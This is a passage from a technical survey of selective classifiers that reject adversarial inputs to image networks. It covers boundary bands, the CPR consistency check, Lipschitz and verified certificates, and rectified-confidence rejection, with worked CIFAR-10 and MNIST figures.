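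How much this helps depends on how quickly the base classifier's robust error rises between ε′ and ε. Laidlaw and Feizi provide data on this for one CIFAR-10 network, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-5. They attacked it at several l∞ radii and fitted a normal distribution to the images' distances from the boundary, counting distances for misclassified images as negative. The fitted mean was 0.0298 (7.6/255) and the standard deviation was 0.0406 (about 10.4/255). The last column of the table is calculated from this fit.

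| α | Inner radius | Best band | Radius ε′ | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 36.4% |
| 0.25 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 40.1% |
| 0.5 | 4/255 | 2/255 | 6/255 | 43.9% |
| 0.75 | 6/255 | 1/255 | 7/255 | 47.7% |
| 1 | 8/255 | none | 8/255 | 51.5% |

A developer who requires this network to answer at perturbations up to 2/255 could expect rejection to cut the risk from about 51% to about 40%. The network is weak by current standards. A stronger one, published by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021, kept 79% accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255 when Tramèr attacked it. If its accuracy falls linearly between those two sizes, it is about 76% at 5/255 and 66% at 8/255, so rejection would again cut the risk by around ten percentage points at α = 0.25.

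These estimates come from attacks, so the true risks may be higher. They also assume a rejector that finds every input in the band. Computing the exact distance to a neural network's boundary is infeasible, so in practice the rejector has to run its own attack on each input and will miss some of those in the band.

Laidlaw and Feizi built such rejectors, and their measurements fit the theory well. Without a band, their network misclassified 22.9% of clean images, and an adversary could cause mistakes on 50.9%. With a band of 4/255, it classified 62.9% of clean images correctly, rejected 30.1% and misclassified 7.0%. The adversary could cause accepted mistakes on only 29.2%. At α = 0 the stratified risk includes every clean image that is rejected or misclassified, a total of 37.1%. It shouldn't be higher, because the base classifier's robust error at 4/255 is an upper bound on the risk and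 equals this share. The band therefore lowered the risk at α = 0 from about 51% to about 37%.

With a band of 8/255, accepted mistakes fell further, to 11.7%. But the network now classified only 49.7% of clean images correctly, so the risk at α = 0 was at least 50.3%, almost the same as without a band. This agrees with the bound, since δ = 1 makes ε′ equal to the full budget again. Comparing accepted mistakes alone would have favored the widest band.

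A band that suits one α can be a poor choice for another. With the budget still at 8/255, a band of 3/255 has a constant bound for α up to 0.25. Beyond that, the radius ε′ grows by the same amount as the inner radius. It equals the budget at α = 0.625 and reaches 11/255 at α = 1, where the fitted distribution gives a risk of 63%, compared with 51.5% for the base classifier. A developer who doesn't know which α users will care about has to choose a width that balances the risk at small α against the risk at large α.

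### Whether another rejector could do better

The band is only one way of choosing what to reject. Chen and colleagues show that for some data no selective classifier can beat the bound. In their example an input is a single number, and its class is −1 or +1. For a constant β between 0 and 1/2, the data consist of four points:

| Input | Class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4ε | −1 | (1 − β)/2 |
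| −αε/4 | −1 | β/2 |
| αε/4 | +1 | β/2 |
| 4ε | +1 | (1 − β)/2 |

The base classifier predicts +1 for inputs above −ε and −1 for inputs below it. It misclassifies only the point at −αε/4, and perturbations of size (1 + α)ε/2 do not change that, so its robust error at ε′ is β/2. Any selective classifier does at least as badly. The two middle points have different classes and are only αε/2 apart, so each lies within the other's inner radius. Whatever the classifier returns at αε/4, at least one of the two points counts as an error.

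The four-point example proves that the inequality can hold with equality, but it's a weak test of the radius. The base classifier's robust error in the example is β/2 at every radius below ε, so the example would be equally consistent with a theorem that required robustness only at ε/10.

A simpler example identifies the radius. Suppose the budget is 8 steps and the inner radius is 2, so α = 0.25. Half the inputs are at −5 with class −1, and half are at 5 with class +1. A base classifier that predicts +1 from 0 upwards has no robust error at any radius below 5 steps, and an error of 50% at 5 steps. The point −3 is 2 steps from the left-hand input and 8 from the right-hand one. If a selective classifier returns −1 there, the adversary can move the right-hand input to −3 and cause an accepted mistake. If it returns +1 or ⊥, it fails on the left-hand input within the inner radius. Its risk is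 therefore at least 50%, whichever points it rejects. For other values of α and ε, placing the inputs at −(1 + α)ε/2 and (1 + α)ε/2 has the same effect.

### From a detector back to a classifier

Tramèr had earlier proved the theorem for α = 0 and δ = 1/2. In this case, a classifier with robust error β at ε/2 can be converted into a selective classifier whose robust error with detection at ε is at most β. Converting the RobustBench record network, which has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, would give about the same robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. But the selective classifier would reject every clean image within 8/255 of the boundary, lowering clean accuracy from 93.6% to about 75%.

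Tramèr also proved the converse. He turns a selective classifier whose robust error with detection at ε is β into a classifier that always answers and whose robust error at ε/2 is at most β. Given a possibly perturbed input x̂, the new classifier runs the selective one and returns its class if it accepts x̂. If the selective classifier rejects x̂, the new one searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that the selective one accepts, and returns the class the selective one assigns to that input. If the search finds nothing, the new classifier guesses.

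To see why this works, suppose the selective classifier handles a clean input x without error, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. Any point the search can reach is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so if the selective classifier accepts that point, it also assigns the correct class. The search always finds an accepted point, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The construction is not computationally efficient, since exhaustively searching the inputs around x̂ is intractable for a neural network.

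The same argument works for the stratified risk at any α, provided that distance comes from a norm. Let the search radius be (1 − α)ε/2, and let the adversary move x by up to (1 + α)ε/2 to x̂. Suppose the selective classifier makes no error on x. The two radii again add up to ε, so any accepted point that the search finds has the correct class. The search can always find one, because the line from x̂ to x contains a point within (1 − α)ε/2 of x̂ and within αε of x, and the classifier must accept every point within αε of x. So a selective classifier with stratified risk β at α yields an always-answering classifier with robust error of at most β at (1 + α)ε/2.

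Together with the band construction, this shows that, for any data distribution, the lowest stratified risk at α that a selective classifier can have equals the lowest robust error that an ordinary classifier can have at radius (1 + α)ε/2. The reject option therefore reduces the radius by (1 − α)ε/2, which is 3/255 for a budget of 8/255 and α = 0.25. Any further benefit would have to come from efficiency or ease of training.

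Tramèr uses the equivalence to check published results. For each of 14 detection methods, he calculated the robust accuracy it implied at half the claimed radius and compared this with the best classifiers then available. In 12 cases, the implied classifier was far better than any known one. For example, David Miller and colleagues reported results on CIFAR-10 in 2019 that amount to at least 75% robust accuracy with detection at an l2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing one had 30%. The most likely explanation is weak testing, since most of these methods had been evaluated only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

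Perhaps nobody has built the implied classifier because it would be too slow to run. Tramèr answers that his construction uses no additional training data, and that data seemed to limit robust classifiers more than computing power did. That evidence is less clear now that Bartoldson and colleagues have found robust accuracy still rising with training compute. But the implied classifier uses its extra computation only when it classifies an image, after training, and it would be odd if a search around each image could add 45 percentage points to robust accuracy.

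Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack can succeed, give some independent support. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% with detection at 8/255. At 8/255 for classification and 16/255 for detection, the figures were 33% and 32%. In both cases, detection covered twice the radius with nearly the same accuracy.

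For a stratified result, the check should use (1 + α)ε/2 instead of half the budget. Chen and colleagues report a best stratified risk of 0.429 on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 and a budget of 8/255. This implies a classifier with about 57% robust accuracy at 4.4/255, which is well within what ordinary classifiers achieve, so the result passes the check.

### Total loss from distances to the boundary

The bound deals with one α at a time. For a rejection loss ℓ that declines with distance, Chen and colleagues give a formula for the total robust loss of the band. Assume that the base classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, that δ is at most 1/2, and that ℓ(0) = 1 and ℓ(ε) = 0. Let p(r) be the density of inputs at distance r from the decision boundary. Then

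L_ε(f_δ; ℓ) = ∫ from 0 to (1 − δ)ε of p(r) dr + ∫ from (1 − δ)ε to (1 + δ)ε of ℓ(r − δε) p(r) dr.

Inputs at a distance r < (1 − δ)ε from the boundary contribute a loss of 1, because the adversary can push them all the way through the band. If r is between (1 − δ)ε and (1 + δ)ε, the adversary can push the input into the band but not past it. The nearest rejected point is r − δε away, so the loss is ℓ(r − δε). Inputs further away contribute nothing.

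The adversary can push an input right through the band only if a wrong region is deep enough that some of it lies outside the band. Suppose the budget is 8 steps and the band 2, and an input's only nearby wrong region starts 5 steps away and is 3 steps thick. Every point in that region is within 2 steps of the boundary, so f_δ rejects all of it. The adversary can only cause a rejection, 3 steps from the input, for a loss of 0.625 under the linear ramp. The formula gives a loss of 1, so it is an upper bound, which is exact when the wrong regions are thick enough to extend beyond the band.

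Laidlaw and Feizi's results for the network they tested suggest that thin regions matter for wide bands. With a band of 8/255, their theorem limits accepted mistakes to the 22.9% of clean images that the base classifier gets wrong, but they measured only 11.7%. Some of this difference may be due to the attack missing mistakes. They found the bound tight for narrow bands.

For a case that can be solved by hand, let the distances be uniform between 0 and 2ε, so that p(r) = 1/(2ε), and use the linear ramp ℓ(r) = 1 − r/ε. Half the inputs are within the budget of the boundary, so the base classifier has a total loss of 0.5. With the band, the left-hand integral is (1 − δ)/2. In the other integral, ℓ(r − δε) falls in a straight line from 2δ to 0 over a distance of 2δε. The area of that triangle is 2δ²ε, and multiplying by the density gives δ². The total is

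L = 0.5 − δ/2 + δ².

This is lowest at δ = 1/4, where it equals 0.4375. At δ = 1/2, the best width for α = 0, it is back to 0.5, so the band gives no improvement.

Out of 1,000 inputs, a band with δ = 1/4 reduces the number with accepted mistakes from 500 to 375. The 125 inputs that no longer have accepted mistakes lie between 0.75ε and ε from the boundary, but the adversary can still get them rejected, at an average loss of 0.375. Another 125, between ε and 1.25ε away, were safe before and now have an average loss of 0.125. The two groups add 62.5 to the 375, for a total loss of 437.5. The selective classifier also rejects 125 clean inputs. This doesn't increase the total, because the adversary could already cause mistakes on all of them, but users would notice these rejections in everyday use.

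The best band is wider when the ramp is steeper. Under the squared ramp, the same calculation gives a total of 0.5 − δ/2 + (2δ)³/6, which is lowest at δ ≈ 0.354, where it is about 0.382. The gain nearly doubles, from 0.0625 to 0.118.

Only the inputs between (1 − δ)ε and (1 + δ)ε affect the comparison with the base classifier. If the density is roughly flat there, the best δ under the linear ramp is therefore 1/4, as in the uniform case, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The distribution that Laidlaw and Feizi fitted to their CIFAR-10 network is nearly flat around 8/255. If the network's mistakes on clean inputs count as full losses, a band of 2/255 would lower the total loss under the linear ramp from 0.515 to about 0.477. This reduction of about 4 points is much smaller than the 11 points at α = 0.25, because the linear ramp still assigns a substantial loss to late rejections.

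### When rejecting makes things worse

Now suppose every input is 1.1ε from the boundary. The adversary can't cross it within the budget, so the base classifier has no loss at all. A band with δ of at least 0.1 comes within the adversary's reach, and the total loss under the linear ramp becomes

ℓ(1.1ε − δε) = δ − 0.1.

With δ = 1/4 the loss is 0.15, and with δ = 1/2 it is 0.4. The band has no mistakes to prevent here, so it only lets the adversary force rejections. If every input were 0.9ε from the boundary instead, the base classifier would have a loss of 1, and a band with δ = 1/4 would cut it to 0.35.

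In general, the band reduces the loss by 1 − ℓ(r − δε) on each input whose distance r from the boundary is between (1 − δ)ε and ε, and increases it by ℓ(r − δε) on each input with r between ε and (1 + δ)ε. The band helps if the total reduction is larger than the total increase. A developer can check this by attacking the base classifier at several radii below and above the budget ε, since the rise in robust error from one radius to the next is the share of inputs whose distance from the boundary lies between the two.

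Training can leave the boundary just outside the budget, as Risse and colleagues warn, so it is important to look beyond the budget. This seems to have happened with the MNIST network that Chen and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to 0.3. When the network used a confidence threshold, and a rejection counted as an error only when the image was clean, it failed on 8.4% of the images at that budget but on every image at a budget of 0.4. The boundary therefore probably lies between 0.3 and 0.4 for most images. CPR, the practical version of the band, used a width of 0.1 on this network, so perturbations of between 0.2 and 0.3 could be enough to get these images rejected. The squared ramp gives a ninth of its weight to that range, and the fourth-power ramp gives it only about 1%. The network's loss was higher with CPR than with the threshold under the squared ramp (0.133 against 0.097),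 but lower under the fourth-power ramp (0.059 against 0.087).

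## Rejecting inputs whose prediction changes nearby

A classifier can run PGD on each image it receives to search for a small perturbation that changes its prediction, and reject the image if the search succeeds. The rejected images approximate the band around the decision boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi proposed this method in 2019 and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tramèr used an idealised version with a perfect search in his proofs.

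Chen and colleagues developed the idea into consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). They credit both predecessors but say they were the first to implement and evaluate the defence systematically. This slightly overstates their contribution, since Laidlaw and Feizi had already measured several band widths. Chen and colleagues mainly added a rule for choosing the width and attacks designed to get past the search.

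### The algorithm

CPR needs a trained base classifier and three settings: the consistency radius ε̃, the number of steps m and the step size η. For an input x, which an adversary may have perturbed, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on x and record the predicted class, ŷ.
2. Start the search at x₀ = x.
3. Take m steps of PGD away from ŷ. The steps have size η and lower the probability of ŷ without straying more than ε̃ from x: xᵢ = Π( xᵢ₋₁ + η · sign(∇L(xᵢ₋₁, ŷ)) ).
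4. Run the network on the last point, x_m.
5. If the class has changed, return ⊥. Otherwise, return ŷ.

An ordinary PGD attack moves an input away from its correct class. The correct class isn't available in deployment, so CPR moves the input away from its predicted class instead. CPR also starts from x rather than a random point nearby, so the same image always gets the same decision.

Suppose an adversary perturbs a "speed limit 60" sign just enough that the classifier predicts 100. The search modifies the input to lower the probability of 100, and the prediction flips back to 60 within a few steps. The classifier therefore rejects the input and hands over to the driver. It can't answer 60 instead, because a genuine 100 sign near the boundary might flip to 60 in the same way.

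CPR needs only the network's outputs and gradients, so a developer can add it to a finished network without retraining. The algorithm doesn't use the rejection loss, so users with different losses can share one classifier. A developer who knows the loss should still consider it when choosing the radius, because a wider band suits a steeper ramp.

The base classifier must already be fairly robust. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 85.7% of clean images correctly, but only 31.9% when PGD could perturb them by up to 36/255 in the l2 norm. A consistency search of the same strength would therefore reject more than half of all clean images.

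### Setting the consistency radius

The developer first decides what share of correctly classified clean inputs the system may reject. They then run CPR at several radii on the images in a labelled validation set that the base classifier gets right. They choose the largest radius that keeps the rejection rate at about the permitted level.

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 validation images per dataset. They tried radii from 0.05 to 0.2 on MNIST, and from 0.004 to 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. They allowed up to 1% of correctly classified images to be rejected on MNIST and 5% on the other two. The CIFAR-10 validation set had about 850 correctly classified images, so 5% is only about 42 images, and the true rejection rate could easily differ from the measured rate by a percentage point.

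The limit doesn't apply to images the base classifier gets wrong, since rejecting those is usually an improvement. The overall rejection rate is therefore higher than the limit. With an adversarially trained base network, CPR rejected 9.57% of all clean CIFAR-10 test images. The accuracies Chen and colleagues report imply that it rejected about 5% of the correctly classified images and a third of the misclassified ones.

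| | MNIST | SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted rejection rate | 1% | 5% |
| Consistency radius ε̃ | 0.1 | 0.0055 (1.4/255) |
| Steps m | 20 | 10 |
| Step size η | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Band width δ = ε̃/ε | 0.33 | 0.175 |
| Predicted end of the flat part, α = 1 − 2δ | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The last row comes from the theory of the exact band. The risk should stay constant until α reaches 1 − 2δ, because the adversary can force a rejection within the inner radius only on images that it could also push all the way across the band. The rise begins at a distance of 0.1 on MNIST and 5.2/255 on CIFAR-10, which is the budget minus twice the consistency radius.

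The measurements roughly agree with the prediction. With the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the risk was 0.433 at every measured α up to 0.2, and the reported ramp losses imply about the same risk at 0.5. On MNIST, the risk rose from 0.039 at α = 0 to 0.043 at 0.2. The rise starts earlier than predicted, but it amounts to only four of the 1,000 images tested. The ramp losses imply a risk of roughly 0.08 at 0.5, which is beyond the predicted end of the flat part.

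The limit on clean rejections can prevent the developer from using the best band. For α = 0.25 and a budget of 8/255, that band is 3/255 wide, about twice the width that Chen and colleagues used. With their narrower band, the base classifier has to be robust at 6.6/255 instead of 5/255. Widening the band toward 3/255 would lower this requirement, but more clean inputs would be rejected.

CPR can also be used without knowing the adversary's budget. The consistency radius stays fixed, so a budget of 16/255 gives δ = 0.088. The curve should then be flat up to α = 0.82, but the base classifier has to withstand perturbations of 14.6/255. In both cases, the band takes 1.4/255 off the radius at which the base classifier must be robust.

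### The effect of radius and steps, and the running cost

Chen and colleagues found that a larger radius lowered the risk at α = 0 but raised it at large α, as the theory predicts. CPR also rejected more clean inputs when the radius was larger. On CIFAR-10, increasing the radius from 0.004 to 0.006 moves the predicted end of the flat part from α = 0.75 to 0.62.

Taking more steps also lowered the risk at α = 0 and could raise it at large α, but for a different reason. A longer search finds more of the inputs that belong in the band, without changing the band's intended width. The improvement soon became small, which may partly be due to how far the search can travel. Five steps of 0.001 cover at most 0.005, which is less than the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.0055, so a five-step search can't reach the edge of the region it should check. Ten steps can reach it with a few left to change direction.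 If a developer increases the radius, the number of steps m times the step size η should still be comfortably larger than the radius.

The search makes CPR slow. Each input requires m forward and m backward passes through the network, plus two forward passes for the predictions. On CIFAR-10, with 10 steps, that is 12 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with one forward pass for the base classifier. If a backward pass takes as long as one or two forward passes, classifying an image takes 22 to 32 times as long. On MNIST, with 20 steps, it takes 42 to 62 times as long. Stopping the search as soon as the class changes would save little time, because most clean images pass the check and need every step.

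Laidlaw and Feizi already considered this amount of computation a drawback, and Chen and colleagues list a defence that needs less of it as future work. There seems to have been little direct follow-up on CPR since, although the general idea is still current. *Learning to Verify* (2026), on detecting adversarial inputs, lists agreement checking as one of three approaches to rejection, alongside models with separate outputs for prediction and rejection and training with a reject option.

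### When the search misses the boundary

If the search changes the prediction, it has found a point on the other side of the decision boundary, so the boundary must be within the consistency radius. If the prediction stays the same, the search may have missed a nearby boundary.

PGD can miss a nearby change in prediction in several ways. It follows the gradient from a single starting point, so it may head towards one class when the nearest boundary is with a different class. It may also enter a thin region of another class and leave it before the last step, which is the only one that CPR checks. If the network is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the search never leaves the starting point, and CPR accepts the image. An adversary who knows the network can run the same search in advance and keep looking for a perturbation that CPR accepts.

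These misses affect only half of the proof for the boundary band. Every rejection still comes with a nearby point of a different class, so the argument about rejections still holds. The argument about accepted mistakes depends on accepted points having no boundary within the consistency radius, which PGD can't establish. CPR may therefore reject fewer inputs and accept more mistakes than the exact band. The theoretical bound doesn't cover CPR's accepted answers, so developers have to estimate CPR's risk with attacks.

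Even a perfect search would test only whether a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. CPR accepted about two thirds of the clean CIFAR-10 images that its adversarially trained base network got wrong. The check seems to catch some inputs that belong to no class. With a band of 4/255, Laidlaw and Feizi's classifier rejected 94% of images of pure noise.

### Replacing the search with a certificate

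A certified check accepts an input only if it can prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. Tramèr notes that such a check can replace the perfect search in his construction but may reject more inputs, because it sometimes fails to prove that a stable prediction is stable.

Leino and colleagues build the check into the network. A network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a quantity can change per unit of change in the input. Let zᵢ be the score of class i, Kᵢ a Lipschitz constant for that score, and j the predicted class. Within a radius r, a rival's score can rise by at most Kᵢr and the leading score can fall by at most K_j·r. The network therefore gives rejection a score of its own,

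z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of ( zᵢ + (Kᵢ + K_j)·r ),

and returns ⊥ unless z_j is higher. Suppose the sign reader gives 60 a score of 9 and 100 a score of 5, and both constants are 10. At a radius of 0.1, the rejection score is 5 + 20 × 0.1 = 7, so the reader answers 60. At a radius of 0.25 it is 10, and the reader rejects the image.

The constants depend only on the weights, so Leino and colleagues calculate them once, by multiplying the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. The check then needs no search or backward passes. Their network certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds.

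Unlike CPR, this check usually requires special training. The ordinarily trained network's constants were so large that the check could not certify any test image. Leino and colleagues train with ⊥ as an extra class that is never the right answer, so the network learns to classify inputs correctly and keep its constants small.

Their results show how much the two kinds of check can differ on the same network. The middle columns give the share of test images that the network classified correctly and that passed the check.

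| Dataset and l2 radius | Correct on clean images | Correct and stable under PGD | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a PGD check would reject 7.8% of the test images despite a correct prediction, and the certified check would reject 18.6%. The difference of 10.8 percentage points is images for which PGD found no change in prediction but the certified check could not rule one out. Some may have a boundary nearby that PGD missed. Others may be safe, since the constants bound how fast the scores can change anywhere, and the scores may change much more slowly around a particular image.

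The Lipschitz check can also give a proven limit on the stratified risk, which CPR can't. The check uses radius (1 − α)ε/2, the best band width for the given α. If the correct class of a clean image leads by enough to pass the check at the larger radius (1 + α)ε/2, a perturbation of up to αε leaves enough of that lead to pass at (1 − α)ε/2, so the classifier answers correctly everywhere within the inner radius αε. To get a wrong class accepted, the adversary would have to remove the whole lead and then give the wrong class a lead that passes the check, which takes a perturbation larger than (1 + α)ε/2 + (1 − α)ε/2 = ε.

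The stratified risk at α is therefore at most the share of images that the network gets wrong or can't certify at radius (1 + α)ε/2. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, this share is 41.6% at a radius of 36/255. With α = 0.25, that radius corresponds to an l2 budget of ε = 57.6/255, so the stratified risk at this α and budget is at most 41.6% under any attack.

The check still isn't a direct replacement for CPR in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used the l∞ norm. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying the layers' factors gives loose limits in that norm, and they recommend other certification methods for it. In the l2 norm, certified accuracy has improved. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, cite a best result of 78.1% on CIFAR-10, almost 20 points higher than the table's result at about the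 same radius.

Some certificates are probabilistic. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. It also gives a radius within which that answer stays the same, except with a small chosen probability of error. In Leino and colleagues' comparison, it certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images, against 58.4% for their own network, but took more than ten hours on the test set. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of certificate in *Robust Privacy* to protect users' data: if all inputs within the radius receive the same answer, the answer reveals little about which of them the user submitted. They too found that more noisy copies gave better results but required more computation per query.

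### When the certificate is wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the code that issues it has bugs. Tobler and colleagues found that the program published by Leino and colleagues certified any output in which all the class scores were equal. An adversary could search for an input that produced such an output, and the program would accept it at any radius. Another bug allowed someone who supplied a network to make it look far more robust than it was. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for one doctored MNIST network at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

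Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and used a program verifier to prove that the code does what the mathematics requires. It takes about 8 milliseconds per output. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test images, and attacks showed that a sound check could have certified at most another 1.72 percentage points. Requiring proof therefore causes few extra rejections for an easy dataset and a small radius. Their CIFAR-10 network did much worse, with a certified accuracy of 35.95%, partly because the verified program handles only simple architectures. The network classified only 57.7% of clean images correctly.

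Even verified code can issue false certificates, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched normally trained networks at the usual radii and found no certified test image that another ordinary image file could refute. But an adversary who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger without changing the Lipschitz constants. On a CIFAR-10 network altered this way, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. His improved check adds an allowance for rounding to the lead that the predicted class must have. It still takes milliseconds per input but certifies somewhat fewer inputs. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger should use the allowance, though a developer who trained the network can probably do without it.

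## Training a confidence score to reject wrong predictions

CPR searches around every image, so classification on CIFAR-10 takes more than twenty times as long. A score that the network computes along with its answer takes almost no extra time. One such score is confidence, the probability given to the predicted class, but an adversary can make the network assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduce rectified rejection in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. Their method keeps the confidence and trains a second output to correct it.

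Rectified rejection is meant to reject wrong predictions, whether or not anyone altered the input. Most earlier detectors were designed to reject adversarial inputs, which made sense for ordinarily trained networks. But an adversarially trained network classifies many attacked images correctly, and a perfect detector of adversarial inputs would reject all of those correct predictions.

### True confidence

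The true confidence of an input is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose the sign reader assigns a probability of 0.7 to 60 when the input is a "speed limit 60" sign. Its confidence and true confidence are both 0.7. If a perturbation makes it assign 0.7 to 100 instead, its confidence is still 0.7, but its true confidence is at most 0.3 because the probabilities sum to 1.

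The same arithmetic works for any confidence c above 1/2. The true confidence equals c if the prediction is right, and is at most 1 − c, which is below 1/2, if the prediction is wrong. A threshold of 1/2 on the true confidence therefore separates right predictions from wrong ones without error.

The separation can fail at lower confidences. A network might misclassify one image, giving the wrong class 0.46 and the correct class 0.44, and classify another correctly with a confidence of only 0.40. The wrong prediction then has the higher true confidence, 0.44 compared with 0.40.

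Pang and colleagues measured how much this score could help a rejector. They trained two ResNet-18s, which are 18-layer image networks, on CIFAR-10, one ordinarily and one adversarially. The thresholds reject at most 5% of the correctly classified images, and the last two columns show the accuracy on the remaining images.

| Network and test images | No rejection | Confidence threshold | True-confidence threshold |
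|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100% |
| Ordinary, ten-step PGD | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained, clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarially trained, ten-step PGD | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

The 100% for the ordinary network under attack is based on at most about 22 accepted images, because the network classified only about that many of the 10,000 attacked images correctly. The adversarially trained network gives a better idea of the possible gain, because it makes thousands of correct predictions that the threshold can accept.

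Computing the true confidence of an image requires its correct label, which is unknown for a new image. The labels of the training images are known, so a network can learn from those images to predict the true confidence.

### A learned factor and its loss

The rectified confidence is the confidence multiplied by a learned factor A(x) between 0 and 1:

R(x) = c(x) · A(x).

If T(x) is the true confidence and c(x) is the classifier's confidence, the ideal correction factor is A*(x) = T(x)/c(x). It is exactly 1 when the prediction is right and usually well below 1 when it is wrong. Pang and colleagues learn this factor instead of predicting T(x) directly because c(x) already equals T(x) for every right prediction. This makes the factor easier to learn, and they argue that it also keeps the classifier and the rejector from competing for the network's capacity.

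The network has two heads on a shared body. The body turns the image into a list of features. One head turns these features into class probabilities, and the other, a small extra network, turns them into A(x). Both outputs come from a single pass through the body, so the rejector adds little computation.

The loss for the factor is the binary cross-entropy between the rectified and the true confidence,

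L_RR = −T log R − (1 − T) log(1 − R),

which is lowest when R = T. Suppose the sign reader gives 100 a probability of 0.6 and the correct class, 60, a probability of 0.1. With A = 1, the rectified confidence is 0.6 and the loss is about 0.88. With the ideal factor of 1/6, the rectified confidence is 0.1 and the loss falls to about 0.33.

This loss could also change the classifier in unwanted ways, so the training program blocks some of its gradients. The program always treats T as a fixed target, because training could otherwise lower the loss by moving the probability of the correct class toward a bad estimate. When the prediction is right, the program also treats the confidence c inside R as fixed, which keeps training from concentrating on images the network already classifies correctly. When the prediction is wrong, the gradient still passes through c, so the loss can reduce the confidence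 of the wrong answer directly as well as through A.

The classifier, with weights θ, and the factor, with weights φ, train together on attacked images:

min over θ, φ of E[ L_T(x*, y; θ) + λ · L_RR(x*, y; θ, φ) ],

where x* is the point within the budget that maximises the attack loss L_A(x′, y; θ).

L_T is the classification loss of whichever adversarial training method the developer uses. Pang and colleagues combined the factor with standard PGD training, TRADES and CCAT, and set λ to 1 without tuning it. In this objective, the attack looks for inputs that fool the classifier, and the factor learns from those inputs. A developer could also let the training attack target the factor.

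### The separability theorem

A learned factor won't equal the ideal one exactly. Pang and colleagues measure the error at an input by a number ξ, from 0 up to but not including 1. The factor has error ξ at x if it satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- |A(x) − A*(x)| ≤ ξ/2, or
- |log( A(x)/A*(x) )| ≤ log( 2/(2 − ξ) ).

The theorem applies to any input where the factor has error ξ and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ). The rectified confidence of such an input is above 1/2 if the input is classified correctly and below 1/2 if it is misclassified.

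For the proof, let k = 1 − ξ/2. The requirement that c exceeds 1/(2 − ξ) then becomes ck > 1/2.

A correct prediction has an ideal factor of 1, so A is at least k under either condition. The rectified confidence is therefore at least ck, which is above 1/2.

For a wrong answer, the true confidence T is at most 1 − c. If the factor satisfies the condition on the difference, A is at most A* + (1 − k). Multiplying by c gives

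R ≤ T + c(1 − k) ≤ (1 − c) + c − ck = 1 − ck < 1/2.

If the factor satisfies the condition on the ratio, A is at most A*/k, so R ≤ T/k ≤ (1 − c)/k. Since c > 1/(2k), R < (2k − 1)/(2k²). This bound is at most 1/2, because 2k − 1 ≤ k² is equivalent to (k − 1)² ≥ 0.

With ξ = 0.2, the factor may be off by up to 0.1, and the confidence must exceed 1/1.8, or about 0.556. Suppose the sign reader has a confidence of 0.6 in its prediction on each of two images, both showing a 60 sign. It reads the first correctly, so the ideal factor is 1, the learned factor is at least 0.9, and the rectified confidence is at least 0.54. It reads the second as 100 and gives the remaining 0.4 to 60, so the ideal factor is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667, the learned factor is at most 0.767, and the rectified confidence is at most 0.46. A threshold of 1/2 therefore accepts the correct prediction and rejects the wrong one.

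At a confidence of 0.52, the same error would be too large. A right answer could score as low as 0.468. If a wrong answer leaves a probability of 0.48 for the correct class, its ideal factor is 0.923, so the learned factor could reach 1 and the score could reach 0.52.

A developer doesn't know ξ at a new input, because computing it requires the true label. Pang and colleagues argue that a fixed confidence threshold still helps. If the system first rejects every input with a confidence of γ or less, the theorem covers all remaining inputs at which ξ is below 2 − 1/γ. For γ = 0.7, these are the remaining inputs where the factor is off by less than about 0.286. The developer can't tell which inputs these are, but the threshold of 1/2 on the rectified confidence still sorts them correctly.

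### Temperature

The network's class scores are divided by a number τ, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Lowering τ increases the largest probability and leaves the predicted class unchanged. For example, lowering τ from 1 to 1/2 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

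If the first class is correct, lowering the temperature raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.66, above the threshold of 0.556 for ξ = 0.2. If the class with 0.3 is correct, the true confidence falls to 0.24. A lower temperature therefore widens the gap between right and wrong answers and makes more predictions confident enough for the theorem to apply.

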